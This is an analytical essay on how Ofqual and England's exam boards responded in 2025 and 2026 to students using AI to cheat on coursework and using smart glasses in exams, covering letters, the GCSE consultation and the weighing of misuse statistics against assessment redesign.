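When Ofqual released its malpractice figures in December 2024 and December 2025, most of the attention went to the totals, phones and cases against schools. In 2026, Ofqual issued a public warning about malpractice under the headline *Thousands of students risk their qualifications by taking phones into exam hall*. That emphasis is justified, since boards recorded about 22 phone cases for every AI plagiarism case in summer 2025.

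Ofqual has said little about why the counts change. In May 2026 it told FE Week that it had no data on the reasons for trends in malpractice, and that a rise in reports might reflect better detection.

Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, had by then been raising concerns about coursework for some time. At an earlier Festival of Education, an annual schools conference, he said Ofqual was considering whether "any action is needed", according to FE Week's *Ofqual considering ‘action’ amid AI coursework concerns*. Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that he told MPs in January 2026 that concern was growing, particularly about A level history and English. He had also told the Department for Education of his "anxiety" and commissioned internal research on the extent of students' AI misuse, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss signals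 anxiety to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*.

### The March letter

On 3 March 2026 Bauckham wrote to the exam boards about phones and AI (Ofqual, *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice*, 2026). He said phones accounted for almost half of the roughly 5,000 malpractice cases a year. He acknowledged that the number of detected AI cases "remains relatively low" and relied instead on "significant concern among teachers, leaders and others" about the real extent of misuse.

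He asked the boards to explain more clearly what counts as misuse and to get better at deterring, detecting and preventing it. In particular, he wanted a "more rigorous approach to candidate and teacher authentication of work". He also expected boards to make full use of their penalties, and noted that students lost an entire GCSE or A level in 1,125 cases in 2025. Very few of those cases can have been for AI misuse, because only about 27 plagiarism cases of any kind led to the most severe type of penalty.

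That week Bauckham also told a conference what students say when he asks them privately whether they use AI for a piece of work. Booth (2026), in *Ofqual boss hears pupils’ confessions on AI*, quotes a typical answer: "please don't tell my teacher but yes I do". This is weak evidence of cheating because the question covered any use of AI for any piece of work, including research that the coursework rules allow. The students' wish to keep it from their teachers suggests that some thought they were doing something wrong, but they may not know the rules well.

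Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026), published on 9 March, told school leaders that passing off AI-produced coursework as one's own is cheating and puts honest students at a disadvantage. In the Schools Week article *We all must do more to prevent AI coursework cheating*, Bauckham advised teachers to tell students this explicitly, because those who have grown up with helpful technology may not find it obvious.

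These measures could reduce the number of AI cases that reach Ofqual if teachers question students more closely before they sign their declarations, or increase it if the exam boards run more checks afterwards. A fall in cases after March 2026 would therefore not mean that the boards had ignored the letter.

### What the boards said

The boards had until the end of March to reply. Bauckham said they had made "some interesting proposals", but all four refused to give Schools Week copies of their letters (Booth, *Scrapping essays over AI fears ‘never off the table’, says Ofqual boss*, April). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what each board promised or whether it has done it.

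JCQ, responding publicly for the boards, said in March that malpractice was "not widespread", though it agreed that new technology required the boards to keep adapting. In April it said it would strengthen its guidance for teachers and continue developing models to detect AI. "Not widespread" is a fair description of proven malpractice as a whole, but it would be fair for AI misuse in coursework only if the boards found most of it, which is unlikely.

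One visible change is Pearson's new AI declaration for coursework. It fits Bauckham's request for stricter authentication, although Pearson may have planned it anyway. A declaration makes the rules harder to overlook and a false statement easier to punish, but it does little to help a teacher tell whether the statement is true.

Ofqual also sent awarding organisations an advice note on AI malpractice. According to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*, the note explains how existing rules apply and says that organisations should review the design of their assessments as well as their controls. It creates no new requirements.

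### From closer checks to changing the assessment

In March, Bauckham repeated warnings against taking "the easy option" of removing coursework, saying that researching and writing an essay is such a powerful learning experience. In April he told Schools Week that scrapping it could "never be off the table" and might be right in some cases. To keep it, he suggested, teachers could review the work with students at more "checkpoints" and sign off each stage, or students could give more references and footnotes.

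In July his emphasis moved to the design of new qualifications. *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reported that he was due to promise in a speech "far, far more scrutiny" of any written coursework in reformed qualifications for 16- to 18-year-olds. His example was UCL's law school, which had decided to use more in-person assessment. In October he described "outsourcing" students' thinking to AI as an "assault" on human potential, according to *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (Tes, 2026).

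On 18 November, Bauckham announced the decision to propose changes. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) puts AI first, reversing the order of the March letter. Bauckham thanked the boards for their work since March, but wrote that it is "increasingly difficult to establish reliably" whether unsupervised extended writing is entirely the student's own. Ofqual would "soon" propose changes to coursework in A level history and the three A level English qualifications, and would consider other subjects where authenticity was at risk. He invited the boards to send their ideas before any formal consultation.

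The letter does not specify what the changes will be. Ofqual could abolish the coursework, move the writing into supervised sessions, or keep the essay and add a conversation about it. As of 5 December 2026, Ofqual had not published the A level proposals.

In his Schools Week article the same day, Bauckham wrote that on unsupervised extended writing "teachers all tell the same story". They have to check essays for signs of AI, which adds to their workload, and then decide when to refer a student to the board, which he called an ethical burden. Tes' *Ofqual* (2026) reported his warning that students who hide their use of AI could lose a whole GCSE or A level. But students weighing the risk may be influenced more by the small chance of being caught than by the worst possible punishment.

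### Smart glasses and other wearables

The second half of the November letter was about exam halls. Ofqual had warned about smart glasses in June, and Bauckham wrote that wearable devices were becoming more sophisticated and "AI-enabled". Glasses with a camera and a small display could, for example, photograph an exam question and show the wearer an answer from a chatbot.

He told the boards to make sure invigilators and other relevant staff are trained to spot and deal with wearables by the summer 2027 exams. He also said the boards could not rely on invigilators alone, and asked them to explain before 30 November what else they would do. Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026) covered the boards' response that day.

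No published count supports or undermines this policy. Ofqual would presumably include smart glasses in its phone category rather than count them separately. Bauckham bases his case on what the devices can do. That seems enough to justify training, which is cheap compared with redesigning an A level and would be useful even if few students ever tried to cheat this way.

### The GCSE consultation

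On 30 November Ofqual opened a consultation on reformed GCSEs, the first of which will be taught from September 2029. Its plans for the first group of subjects include almost no written coursework. Ofqual's *Part 2* (2026) proposes assessing English literature, geography, computing, maths, the sciences and a new GCSE in natural history entirely by exam. The natural history exam would also test fieldwork skills, which make up 20% of the qualification.

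The two exceptions are art and design, which would remain entirely coursework, with the exam board marking one component, and English language, which would keep a separate assessment of speaking. Ofqual is considering whether the speaking assessment should count directly towards the grade.

Not all of this should be attributed to AI. Most GCSEs already have no coursework, and Ofqual's press release (2026) does not mention AI. The education secretary, Lucy Powell, also sent Ofqual policy steers the same day, in the Department for Education's *Letter to Ofqual* (2026). But the exceptions fit Bauckham's view of where the danger lies. He told Schools Week in April that he was less worried about art that students make with paint and pens in front of their teachers, and that digital art raised more questions.

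### Arguments over coursework

Defenders of coursework say that a long essay teaches things an exam cannot, such as how to find sources, choose a question, and change an argument when the evidence doesn't fit. Universities are having a similar dispute. After the Office for Students advised them on protecting assessment from AI, Rust (2026) argued in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that integrity does not require scrapping coursework and returning to traditional exams.

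Bauckham answered in his March letter that a student learns little from an essay that AI has written. Schools could also keep the essay as a task that doesn't count towards the grade. This would remove much of the reason to cheat, but also some of the reason to work hard, and a busy school might drop the essay altogether. That would be a loss for the students who currently do the work honestly.

More exams are also unpopular. The National Education Union and the Association of School and College Leaders, which represents heads, have long argued that GCSEs depend too heavily on final exams. Ofqual has partly addressed this complaint by consulting on limits to exam length, which it says would save an average GCSE student 2.5 to 3 hours. It has not proposed similar limits for A levels, where an extra history or English paper would be most likely to replace the coursework.

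Other people would rather redesign the task. In a comment below Dyson's article, a reader, Clare Russell, suggested letting students use AI as a research partner and then asking them to explain why they accepted some evidence and rejected the rest. A chatbot can write that explanation too, so the idea works much better if the student has to explain in person. A short conversation may be practical, since ten minutes with each of 20 students would take a teacher three hours and 20 minutes. The marking would still have to be consistent across thousands of schools and colleges.

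Bauckham's alternatives vary in strength. Extra footnotes would do little, since a chatbot can supply those too. Checkpoints are better because the teacher sees the argument develop, and a student's inability to discuss last month's draft is stronger evidence than a suspicion about style. But Hannah could still use AI at home between checkpoints, and every checkpoint adds to the workload that teachers already complain about. Having students write the final essay under supervision, from notes the teacher has checked, would remove most of that opportunity while keeping the research.

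Several people and organisations were doubtful about written coursework before the November letter. Quigley suggested in July 2025 that it might not last much longer in A level English. In a policy submission, AQA was cautious about bringing back more coursework, citing workload and inequality as well as malpractice. In 2025 the government's Curriculum and Assessment Review, led by Becky Francis, favoured keeping exams as the main form of assessment and saw generative AI as a risk to written coursework. The inequality argument is older than chatbots, because some students have always had parents or tutors who could improve an essay.

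Wrongful accusations are a concern for both sides, since teachers and detection software can both mistake honest work for AI writing. Bauckham's March request for more detection and full use of penalties increases the danger, because more honest students would come under suspicion and any wrongly found guilty would be punished more heavily. His November plan reduces it, because teachers have much less need to accuse anyone on the basis of style if students write under supervision. This may be the best argument for changing the assessment, and it applies even if misuse is fairly rare.

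### How much the decision owes to the statistics

Bauckham's November argument is about whether anyone can check who wrote the work, so it does not depend on large numbers of students cheating. If a teacher cannot tell whether a student wrote an essay, universities and employers have less reason to trust even an honest student's mark. Ofqual drew the same contrast between coursework and supervised exams in an April 2024 policy paper, before it had published any AI case numbers. It reasoned that exams were less open to misuse because existing rules already keep AI out of the exam hall.

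The penalty count adds little to this. Bauckham treated a low number as compatible with serious hidden misuse, and a high number would have been direct evidence of a problem. Either result could support the same policy, so the count cannot justify it and is useful only alongside other evidence. If copying from AI is common, as surveys indicate, 100 penalties suggest that the present system of suspicion, referral and punishment isn't protecting coursework.

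The teachers' accounts carry more weight, because teachers see the essays and know the students. But teachers who speak to a visiting regulator are not a random sample, and they cannot count the essays that fooled them. Their accounts are good evidence that authentication has become difficult, but much weaker evidence of how many students cheat.

That number matters when deciding how much to give up to prevent cheating. Suppose AI raises a student's coursework mark by 10 percentage points. Coursework is worth a fifth of the A level, so the overall mark rises by 2 points. If grade boundaries are 10 points apart and students are spread evenly between them, about one in five of those who cheat would gain a grade. Among the 90,000 entries assumed earlier, that makes 900 inflated grades if 5% involve misuse and 3,600 if 20% do. Abolishing the coursework would change the course for all 90,000.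 People would disagree about whether preventing 900 unfair grades justifies that, but the case is clearly stronger at 3,600.

Future rates of misuse matter as well as today's, because a redesigned A level may last for many years while AI writing becomes harder to recognise. Ofqual therefore has good reason to act before it can measure misuse precisely. On the present evidence, supervised writing or a conversation about the essay looks easier to justify than outright abolition, because either would deal with much of the authentication problem while placing less of a burden on honest students.

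Ofqual may have better evidence than it has released. Booth reported in March that Ofqual was investigating how students' exam results relate to their performance in longer essays. If coursework marks had risen since the release of ChatGPT but the same students' exam marks had not, that would suggest cheating with AI, though permitted research with chatbots or more generous marking could have a similar effect. Bauckham's November letter included no results from the investigation.
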